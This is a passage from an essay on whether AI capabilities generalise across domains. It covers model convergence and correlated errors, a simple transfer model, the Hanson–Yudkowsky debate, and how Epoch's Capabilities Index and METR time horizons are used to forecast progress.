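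Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The high similarity in the early layers may therefore come from the design of the networks, or from the chance effects that Gröger and colleagues identified, rather than from training. The low similarity in the later layers may be partly due to the models' different vocabularies, since those layers prepare the output.

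On school arithmetic, the models were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on problems that most of them failed (0.76). On questions about science and common misconceptions, they were more alike on the problems that most of them failed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so any model that succeeds has to use one of them, while there are many ways to get a science question right. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing. If it is correct, convergence depends on the task, and models may share a method in mathematics without sharing one elsewhere.

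Even networks of the same design can reach nearly equal scores through different solutions. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave pairs of small networks different training histories, then the same final training. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy, but their representations remained measurably different, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7% of examples. Each got about 1.5% wrong, so they must have made mostly different mistakes.

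### Language models make the same mistakes

Large language models often make the same mistakes. A general ability could explain why they fail the same hard questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that pairs of models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. We would expect this if better models were converging, but it may also be because the questions they still get wrong are mostly ones with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

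*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority did not always choose its answer. This may be partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones, but if their errors were independent, wrong votes would be spread over several options and would win much less often.

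Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would correlate perfectly even if they shared no misconception.

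### Common principles or common origins

Models could develop similar features and make similar errors because of general principles of learning, or because their developers use the same data, designs and model outputs. To test the influence of data, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much data each pair shared. They also built a set of 800,000 pictures, each with a coloured shape and a digit, so they could change the task without changing the pictures. For example, one network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and colour.

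The networks' representations became more alike when the networks shared more data or more of the task, and were most alike when they shared both. Li and colleagues note that several major language models trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and some also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers also give their models similar tasks, so we should expect considerable similarity even without a universal best representation. But the result doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, since the first cause they propose for the similarity is that models must handle more and more of the same tasks.

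Whether models learn the same things also depends on how developers train them. Shi and colleagues proved this for a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Two training runs can represent the same inputs at different distances from each other because the runs start from different random values, and more data won't remove the difference. Adding a common penalty on large parameters does remove it. This supports the idea that pressure towards simplicity can produce convergence, but here the pressure comes from a choice developers make.

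Copying is sometimes the most plausible explanation for similarities between models. Developers can train one model on another's answers, which would pass on its mistakes as well as its knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. General principles of learning seem unlikely to produce such close agreement. A common origin or copied outputs would explain it more easily, though the companies have announced no connection between the two models.

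The best evidence for common principles comes from comparing vision and language models, because they learn from different kinds of data and use different designs. They agree on broad categories well above chance, and copying is unlikely to explain this. But people took the photos and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model may be learning what people find worth recording. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. Two models might both place wolves close to snow because photographers often photograph them together, and their agreement wouldn't show that either had a good concept of a wolf.

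Shared principles probably explain why such different networks learn the same broad structure, while much of the closer agreement between language models probably comes from shared data and tasks. How much each contributes is unknown, because nobody has trained large language models on separate data while keeping everything else the same.

### Similarity between models and transfer within one

Even if all models had exactly the same representation, training them in one skill might not improve any other. Suppose two models have identical features, and both use one set for mathematics and another for law. They would get a perfect score on every measure of similarity, but training one of them further in mathematics might change only the first set and leave it no better at law. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, two networks that had learned the same thousand unrelated skills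 would be just as similar.

Convergence is about how two models handle the same input, while transfer is about two skills in one model. Features shared between skills would be a reason to expect transfer, but the model would also have to use them for both tasks. Usama and Chang found that information about whether an answer would be correct was partly shared between models. When they removed that information from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed, so the models made little use of it.

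Conversely, a developer might find an unusual training method that gives a model a broad ability unlike anything in other models. The model would score low on every measure of similarity to other models, yet improving that ability would make it better at many tasks.

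## What does each view imply for future progress?

Burnham's deep and contingent worlds lead to different forecasts because transfer between tasks is complete in the deep world and absent in the contingent one. Transfer in training experiments was partial, so we need to know how quickly the forecast changes as transfer rises above zero.

### How much a little transfer matters

Suppose developers care about 20 domains, such as mathematics, law and household robotics. Each unit of effort raises ability by 1 in the domain where they spend it and by t in each of the other 19. The value of t is 0 in the contingent world and 1 in the deep world.

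To raise every domain by 1, developers spend the same amount, x, on each. A domain gains x from its own share and 19tx from the others, or x(1 + 19t) altogether. Setting this equal to 1 gives a total cost, 20x, of

20 / (1 + 19t)

No other way of dividing the effort requires less in total, because each unit adds 1 + 19t to the sum of the 20 abilities wherever developers apply it, and that sum has to rise by 20.

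By the same reasoning, if developers neglect one domain and raise the other 19 by 1 each, the neglected domain gains 19t/(1 + 18t).

| Transfer (t) | Effort to raise all 20 domains by 1 | Gain in a neglected domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At t = 0.1, work on law helps law ten times as much as it helps mathematics, but transfer still reduces the work needed for general progress by about two thirds, because the gains in the other 19 domains add up to 1.9, nearly twice the direct gain. A researcher who tested only law and mathematics might miss this and call the transfer negligible. The reduction is larger with more domains. Raising 200 domains by 1 takes 200 units of work without transfer but only 9.6 at t = 0.1, and the work required never exceeds 1/t, or 10 units, however many domains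 there are.

This calculation assumes that all domains are equally hard, that each unit of effort achieves as much as the one before, and that transfer is the same between every pair of domains. The last assumption is the least realistic. In the experiment with five training domains, the other skills gained on average about 0.3 times as much as the trained one, but this transfer was mostly among mathematics, programming and science.

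Suppose instead that the 20 domains form four groups of five, with t = 0.5 inside each group and no transfer between groups. Raising them all by 1 takes 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 6.7 units, almost the same as with uniform transfer of 0.1. But a new domain outside the groups would gain nothing, whereas with uniform transfer it would gain about two thirds as much as the rest. Average transfer can therefore be a good guide to how many units broad progress takes and still give a bad forecast for one unusual task.

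Transfer can also be negative, as it was in some of the reinforcement learning experiments. At t = −0.02, the effort required rises to 32 units. At t = −1/19, about −0.05, losses elsewhere cancel every gain, so no amount of effort can raise all 20 domains.

### Where the two worlds differ

In the deep world, benchmark gains carry over to untested tasks, but in the contingent world they overstate progress on those tasks, because developers work hardest on what they and their customers measure. Opus 5 improved modestly on the private Witness games but made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, as we would expect if transfer were partial.

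In the contingent world, the hundredth skill takes as much work to add as the first, whereas in the deep world a capable model needs little more than an explanation of what the user wants. We could look for this difference by tracking how many expert-written examples successive models need to reach a given standard in a new field. A falling number would be evidence for the deep world, unless developers had only become better at choosing examples.

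If investment slows, progress slows too, even with transfer. Suppose developers spend one unit a year on each of the 20 domains, then cut back to funding only five. With no transfer, those five continue to gain 1 a year and the other 15 stop improving. With t = 0.1, each domain gains 2.9 a year before the cut; afterward, the five funded domains gain 1.4 each and the others 0.5. With t = 1, the annual gain in every domain falls from 20 to 5. Total progress falls to a quarter of its previous rate in all three cases, but transfer spreads the loss across domains, so even skills that keep their funding improve more slowly.

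Forecasts for jobs are harder to derive because a job combines many skills. Suppose each job needs ten skills, chosen at random from a long list, and AI has mastered 80% of the list. AI can do everything in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of jobs. If AI has mastered 95% of the list, the share is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. This holds under both views, so a long period with few fully automated jobs, followed by rapid automation, would not show which view is correct.

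The order in which AI automates jobs would help distinguish the two views. If capabilities rise together because of a few general principles, the order depends on how much general ability each job's hardest task requires. On the contingent view, it depends on which jobs developers find worth training models to do, so an easy job with a small market could be automated later than a difficult one with a large market.

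Some work may not be worth training an AI to do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) recalls a biologist who had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that nobody gains by building a training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, and that people are valuable because they can learn such tasks without custom training systems.

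Progress in AI research could spread to other skills even without transfer. In the deep world, a model that becomes a better AI researcher also becomes better at law and medicine. In the contingent world it does not, but automated researchers could still invent better learning methods or build training tasks for hundreds of other skills. How much this would help depends on what limits those skills. Patel describes robot developers collecting experience in a thousand different homes to teach machines to pick up dishes and fold laundry. Faster research would not directly supply that experience, though a sufficiently good learning method might make most of it unnecessary.

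### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a similar question on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that a single project overtakes the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, the general design that lets a mind learn, and that good architecture comes from deep insights. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights comparable to Judea Pearl's work on causality. His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species' brains have almost the same areas, and five million years of separate evolution left little time for complicated new machinery, yet only humans do science. He concluded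 that a small improvement in design can greatly increase what a mind can learn. In his view, an AI with the right design could absorb human knowledge from the internet and then redesign itself. He thought this might take weeks, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the large store of knowledge, routines and strategies it contains. He compared it to New York, which is powerful because so many people do so many particular things there. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding within a few years and never came close to dominating anything. Engelbart had the key insights, but Hanson argued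 that building useful tools also takes "thousands of small insights" from a large community.

Hanson attributed the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture. Once language let people pass on discoveries, knowledge accumulated over generations without any further large improvement in the brain. If this is right, the comparison with chimpanzees shows what a species can do with accumulated knowledge, and an isolated AI would have little of it.

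According to Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky counted the general factor in human intelligence among the reasons to expect powerful insights into the design of minds. Hanson replied that abilities could correlate because they complement one another, because people choose partners of similar ability, or because of some overall feature of brain chemistry. In a later post, he added that mental tasks need many modules, or specialised parts of the mind, and that this would produce a general factor even if the modules varied independently. This is essentially Thomson's sampling model. Hanson based a forecast on it, arguing that since a system that performs well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, "there's no one place to improve it".

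#### What later events support

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions with events up to about the release of GPT-4 and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson considered promising. Language models overtook it without using its database. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge on a standard and that improvements would spread between developers. He also put more weight on computing power, whereas Yudkowsky estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer.

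The importance of human content is less settled. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his side. But go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself endlessly. Language models, which are far more general, depend on enormous amounts of human writing.

People also disagree about whether progress has come from a few insights or many. The post favours Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements. One commenter replied that the transformer, the network design behind both models, is based on a very simple idea, and that most of the difference between the two models comes from more computation. Other commenters thought the post was too kind to Hanson. The post's author chose which predictions to score and found several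 too vague to score with confidence.

Language models match some of what Yudkowsky and Hanson each expected, but also surprised both of them. One fairly simple learning method works across many subjects, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's thousands of modules. But it needs the huge stock of content and computation that Hanson emphasised. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 used a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for, though the post reports finding no clear prediction of this kind in the debate. None of this settles whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others.

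### Current positions on generalisation

People who expect broad generalisation from scaled-up training can point to GPT-3, which learned many language tasks without a separate project for each. In a later published discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky called this some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", after Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. But Yudkowsky was far from accepting the whole view, and did not believe that developers could reach human-equivalent performance just by extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters and training it on ten trillion samples.

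Patel doubts that the success of pretraining will carry over to reinforcement learning, for which he knows of no public trend as reliable as the fall in pretraining loss. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would require increasing the computation used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold.

Patel's main evidence is that developers pay companies to build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets, and pay doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. He argues that this spending makes little sense if models will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work, is not imminent. He expected it within "the next decade or two".

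He reports two replies from people who expect faster progress. The first is that developers need this laborious training only to create a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it could then work out how machines should learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed where people have failed for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. But developers also need income, and a company could sell a slide-making model now while expecting its research models to make such training unnecessary.

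The other reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it at work. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills and context that are specific to a company and change from day to day.

Heavy spending on specialised data is good evidence against a pure deep world but weak evidence that transfer (t) is close to zero, because training directly on a valuable skill is worthwhile whenever t is below 1. Even at t = 0.1, a developer who wants a model to handle spreadsheets gets ten times as much improvement from training on spreadsheets as from training on anything else.

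Since Patel wrote, models have also made some progress at learning from experience, as in Epoch AI's board game. But they learned by keeping notes within a single test, which is well short of learning a job over several months. Patel had expected gradual improvement of this kind and thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, takes a middle position. He sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can cover in training, and thinks they have the money and the adaptable designs to keep raising scores on all their benchmarks at once. But if our world is closer to the contingent one, he writes, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Broad progress would then last only while revenue and investment grow enough to pay for the data and computation.

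Burnham and Patel could agree about how little transfer there is and still make different forecasts. Burnham's strategy works if developers can list the valuable skills in advance. Patel thinks the list is endless because so many tasks are specific to one workplace or even one day. Covering an endless list would take unlimited work without transfer, but a limited amount if there were even a little transfer to every new task.

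Timelines differ for similar reasons. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, two Epoch AI researchers disagreed about when AI would transform the economy. Ege Erdil expected it to take at least 30 to 35 years, while Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly because they interpreted AI's uneven progress across capabilities differently.

Erdil and Besiroglu, in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggest counting the core competences that AI needs for a very broad economic effect and asking how many it has gained over the past 10 or 15 years. For example, if AI had gained three in 15 years and still needed four, those four would take another 20 years at the same pace. This method works if each competence takes separate work, but the missing ones could arrive together if they depend on a shared ability.

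Opinion about AGI timelines has fluctuated more than AI progress has. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wave of predictions that AGI would arrive soon after OpenAI's o1 and o3, scepticism during 2025, and a sudden return in early 2026 to predictions of imminent explosive progress. It also describes AI becoming a little more useful every month throughout this period.

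### Why a general factor implies neither fast nor smooth progress

A general factor does not measure how fast models improve, because rescaling the benchmarks removes the size of the gains. If every model's distance from the average were ten times as large on every test, the correlations and the factor's share of the variance would be the same. Slow progress in twenty subjects can therefore produce as strong a factor as fast progress.

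A shared ability may also take a lot of resources to improve. In the scaling example, each halving of the reducible loss took a hundred times as much computation. But separate skills can all improve quickly if developers put enough resources into each.

Progress can be less smooth if one underlying ability drives every skill than if the skills improve independently. Suppose 20 skills each improve by an unpredictable amount every year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the skills are independent, good and bad years largely cancel, and the average improvement has a standard deviation of only 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. If one ability drives them all, they have good and bad years together, and the standard deviation of the average stays at 10 points. We would therefore expect a smooth average from many separate projects, though a single ability that grew steadily with computation would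 also produce one.

Hanson has long argued that progress in AI will be smooth. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that intelligence depends on many tools that are not fully general. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was a noticeable jump but thought it no larger than earlier ones in computing. He also expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, but that estimate doesn't follow from smoothness, because smooth progress can also be fast.

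Explosive progress would need strong feedback as well as generality. Suppose each improvement in AI lets researchers, human or automated, make another improvement r times as large. If r is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If r is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last and progress accelerates. Hanson argued in 2008 that diminishing returns usually weaken such loops, while Yudkowsky expected diminishing returns to have little effect until AI was well past human intelligence. The general factor can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't measure how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

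## How well do forecasts from a single capability score work?

Forecasters have to put old and new models on the same scale to extend a trend in general ability. No single benchmark can provide that scale for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Once a benchmark saturates, the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so we can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

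### How Epoch AI estimates the index

The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73% and one at 165 should score 82%. With a slope of 0.2, the same models should score 50%, 88% and 95%.

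Epoch estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best match the published scores. The method depends on some models having taken more than one benchmark. Suppose two models have ECIs of 160 and 165 based on older tests, and they score 27% and 38% on a new one. Those scores imply that the new test has a slope of about 0.1 and a difficulty of about 170. A later model that takes only the new test and scores 50% then gets an ECI of 170. It should score about 88% on the first benchmark above, which it has never taken.

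Many different scales fit the benchmark scores equally well. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope, the formula predicts the same scores. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. An earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress. An ECI of 150 has meaning only in relation to other ECIs, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130.

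*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the technical details of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI wrote the paper with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch's overview of the index lists 41 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them to get an ECI. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, since developers may publish only their best results. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

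The formula gives each model only one capability score. A model with a higher ECI than another should do better on every benchmark in the index, and any exception counts as noise. The formula would fit Burnham's contingent world almost as well as the deep world it seems to assume, provided that developers kept improving models in every subject at a similar pace.

### How well the trend has held

Epoch AI divides the recent history of the index at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It finds that the highest ECI has since risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

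We can use Epoch's table of scores to test how well a forecaster would have done by extending this line. Six models set new records between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini at 136.6 to GPT-5 at 150. The best straight line through those six rises by 14.0 points a year. Extending it to the dates of later record-setting models gives these results:

| Model | Release | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI |
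|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

The largest error is 2.3 points, or about two months of progress, and the last prediction is off by less than half a point after ten months. These errors make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Epoch re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so the 2024 and 2025 scores in its table draw on later data, and a forecaster in August 2025 would have had rougher numbers. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one Epoch table and 153.1 in another.

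The same method would have failed a year earlier. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI of 126.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an ECI of 130. A line through those two scores rises by 3 points a year and reaches only 133 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, but even a line from the bottom of that range reaches only 138. Nothing in the earlier scores showed that developers were about to start training models in a new way.

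The trend may have broken again. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the record at 174 in November 2026, held by Claude Fable 5.2. The line from 2025 predicts about 168 for that date, so the frontier was about five months ahead of the prediction. Part of the gap may come from another re-estimate of the index, which can move scores by a few points. Globaia leaves open whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

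So the index has followed a straight line for as long as developers have kept to one broad way of making progress. That trend is useful, but we can't tell from it, or from the scores behind it, which of Burnham's worlds we live in.

### From an index value to a score on a particular test

Most people who follow the ECI want to know what a model at 175 or 190 will be able to do. Epoch publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI into an expected score, but the curve depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which are estimated from the scores of models already tested on it.

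Forecasts based on early results on a hard test can be far off. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 12% on a new benchmark. This score fits both a slope of 0.1 with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.15 with a difficulty of 163.3. A second model, at 155, should score 18% under the first pair of values and 22% under the second. Changing the testing software can move a score by about that difference, so the second model's result may not show which pair is right. But for a model at 175, the forecast is 62% under the first pair and 85% under the second.

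*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that other methods for predicting benchmark results also became less accurate when the new models were stronger than the ones used to fit the method. Forecasters nearly always have to predict the results of models stronger than those they have data on.

An unfamiliar test can also depend on something the index doesn't measure. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 has 161.6, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Yet Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so no curve based on the ECI could have predicted both results.

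### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a way that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR records how long people take over a set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits this formula:

chance of success = logistic(a × (log h − log t))

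Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and a is a slope. With base-2 logarithms and a = 0.5, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 73% chance for a 15-minute task and a 27% chance for a four-hour task.

This is the ECI formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty, so it is not very surprising that the two measures agree. METR measures difficulty by timing the tasks, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. Globaia gives the observed rate since 2023 as one doubling every 129 days. The close match is partly luck, because the observed rate includes some of the slower period before reasoning models.

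Individual models fit the rule less closely. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points above Opus 4.5 on the ECI, so its time horizon should be about twice as long. The essay on y-axes gives horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is almost two and a half times as long. But the measurements are very uncertain for tasks this long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant similarly estimates time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own version of the index, using values read off a plot.

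When an ECI is converted into hours of work, the result may not hold for every kind of work. METR has repeatedly warned against generalizing this way, because its tasks are fairly tidy ones from software, machine learning and computer security. The essay mentions similar exponential growth in many other fields, though with less rigorous measurements. Even if the growth rates were identical, the time horizons could be very different. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours in software and seven and a half minutes in another field. The software horizon is 64 times as long, a difference of six doublings, so at one doubling every 129 days the other field is about two years behind. It will stay two years behind if both keep doubling at that rate, and fall further behind if its own horizon doubles more slowly. Forecasters therefore need a separate measurement for each field, because the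 delay can't be worked out from the ECI or the software horizon.

### Indices for single domains

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering indices keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks from that domain. A model needs at least two scores in the domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well on the rest.

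Such gaps show which models are unusually good or bad at a subject, and whether a model family has gone from one to the other. They could reveal another "Claudiness", or a sudden jump in one domain after a developer invested in it. Forecasters comparing two models' mathematical ability should use the mathematics index rather than the general one.

However, domain indices can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than other subjects over the long run. Epoch says so plainly, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that mathematical ability rises by 2 points whenever general capability, C, rises by 1, and that the score on a mathematics benchmark is really logistic(a × (2C − d)). We can rewrite this as

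logistic(2a × (C − d/2))

The general index will therefore give the benchmark twice the slope and half the difficulty. When Epoch uses those values to work out a model's mathematical capability, it gets back C, not 2C, because the doubled slope already accounts for the faster growth. This is why all the domain indices rise at about the same overall pace, and their parallel lines are not evidence that abilities rise together.

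Epoch built the cybersecurity index slightly differently because the general ECI contains almost no security benchmarks. It added 34 of them and refitted everything before following the same steps. The same gap means that the general ECI provides very little direct evidence about hacking ability, which is one of the things governments most want to forecast.

### Four skills instead of one

A single capability score doesn't work when the scale includes people as well as models. Skilled people without training in the relevant science score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing, while the best models score about 95%. On ARC-AGI puzzles, many people do very well and many models have done badly. A single scale can't fit both results, because whoever has the higher score should do better on both tests, whatever difficulty and slope each test is assigned.

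Researchers who rebuilt the ECI in September 2026 therefore gave every test-taker four skills. Each benchmark has a weight for each skill, and the expected score depends on the weighted total:

score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ − D)

The s values are the skills, and the w values are the benchmark's weights, which must be positive. The g value is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. Strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers included humans at several levels of ability, from the average person to committees of experts. The researchers used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each skill instead of a single estimate.

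Each skill's name describes the benchmarks that depended on it most. Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI defined "fluid intelligence", and GPQA and FrontierMath were among the tests that defined scientific knowledge and reasoning. A third skill covered long tasks done with tools, and the fourth covered older question-answering tests, which nobody has run on the newest models.

To compare the versions, the researchers measured how much probability each one gave to a score left out of the data, then added up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the scores. The four-skill version's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-skill version's, a difference about 30 times its standard error of 33. It was also about 190 higher than the total for a three-skill version.

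This is good evidence that describing people and models together takes more than one dimension. It is weaker evidence about models alone, because the comparison included the human results and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single scale can't handle. Leaving out one score at a time also tests only whether the method can fill gaps in a table, as BenchPress does, not whether it can predict the scores of next year's models.

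#### Forecast dates and the assumptions behind them

The researchers extended the recent trend in three of the skills to estimate when models would reach various human levels. They left out the fourth because of the missing results.

| Skill | Human level reached by about August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Skilled generalist | Domain expert by spring 2027; top performer by mid-2028 |
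| Long tasks with tools | Skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | All levels | Already passed |

A single index would have hidden the differences between these rows. It would give one date for passing human experts, which would be too late for scientific knowledge and too early for puzzles. But the dates are far less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many sets of skills explain the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets.

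The researchers got consistent skills only by adding two assumptions. The first was that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at every skill, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second was a mild expectation that each new release in a family of models improves on the one before, with larger improvements after longer gaps. Both are reasonable, though a chemistry specialist may not be better than other people at visual puzzles. The second assumption also affects the forecasts, because it partly determines the position of a new model that has few scores, and the trend line runs through that position.

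Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently but fit the scores just as well. In those runs, models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles but about to pass every human level at long tasks. The forecast dates shifted by a few months to years. The human levels for long tasks are based on only a few measurements, so better tests of people might improve these forecasts more than more tests of models would.

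The claim that models have passed every human level in science should also be read narrowly. The tests reward broad recall, and even a specialist with a doctorate knows only part of what they cover. On a test of hazardous chemistry, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%. Doing research is a different task, and the four-skill index does not measure it separately.

### Capability has no natural unit

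All these forecasts use the size of a gain, not just its direction, so they depend on what counts as an equal step. Epoch describes its scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay on y-axes disputes this. A thermometer can show that two temperature increases are equal because physics gives the degree a meaning that doesn't depend on any one thermometer, but units of AI capability have no such independent meaning.

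In the ECI, the logistic formula determines which score gains count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as 10 points, and so does a rise from 50% to 73% or from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. According to the essay, the choice of curve hardly affects the overall picture. Even if we simply number the models in order, their ranks correlate with the ECI at about 0.97.

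A change of unit can matter much more with time horizons. The ECI rises at a constant 14 points a year. If every 5 points doubles the time horizon, the same models' horizon grows about sevenfold each year, and each year's gain in hours is much larger than the last. Progress therefore looks steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of hours, though the two charts contain nearly the same information. Taking hours literally also implies, oddly, that Opus 4.6 gained more over Opus 4.5 (426 minutes) than AI had gained in its whole history up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes).

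So whether AI progress is exponential depends partly on the unit used to measure it. Hours may still be the right unit for some purposes. An employer who wants to hand over a week's work at a time cares about hours, not equal steps in log-odds.

#### The acceleration of 2024

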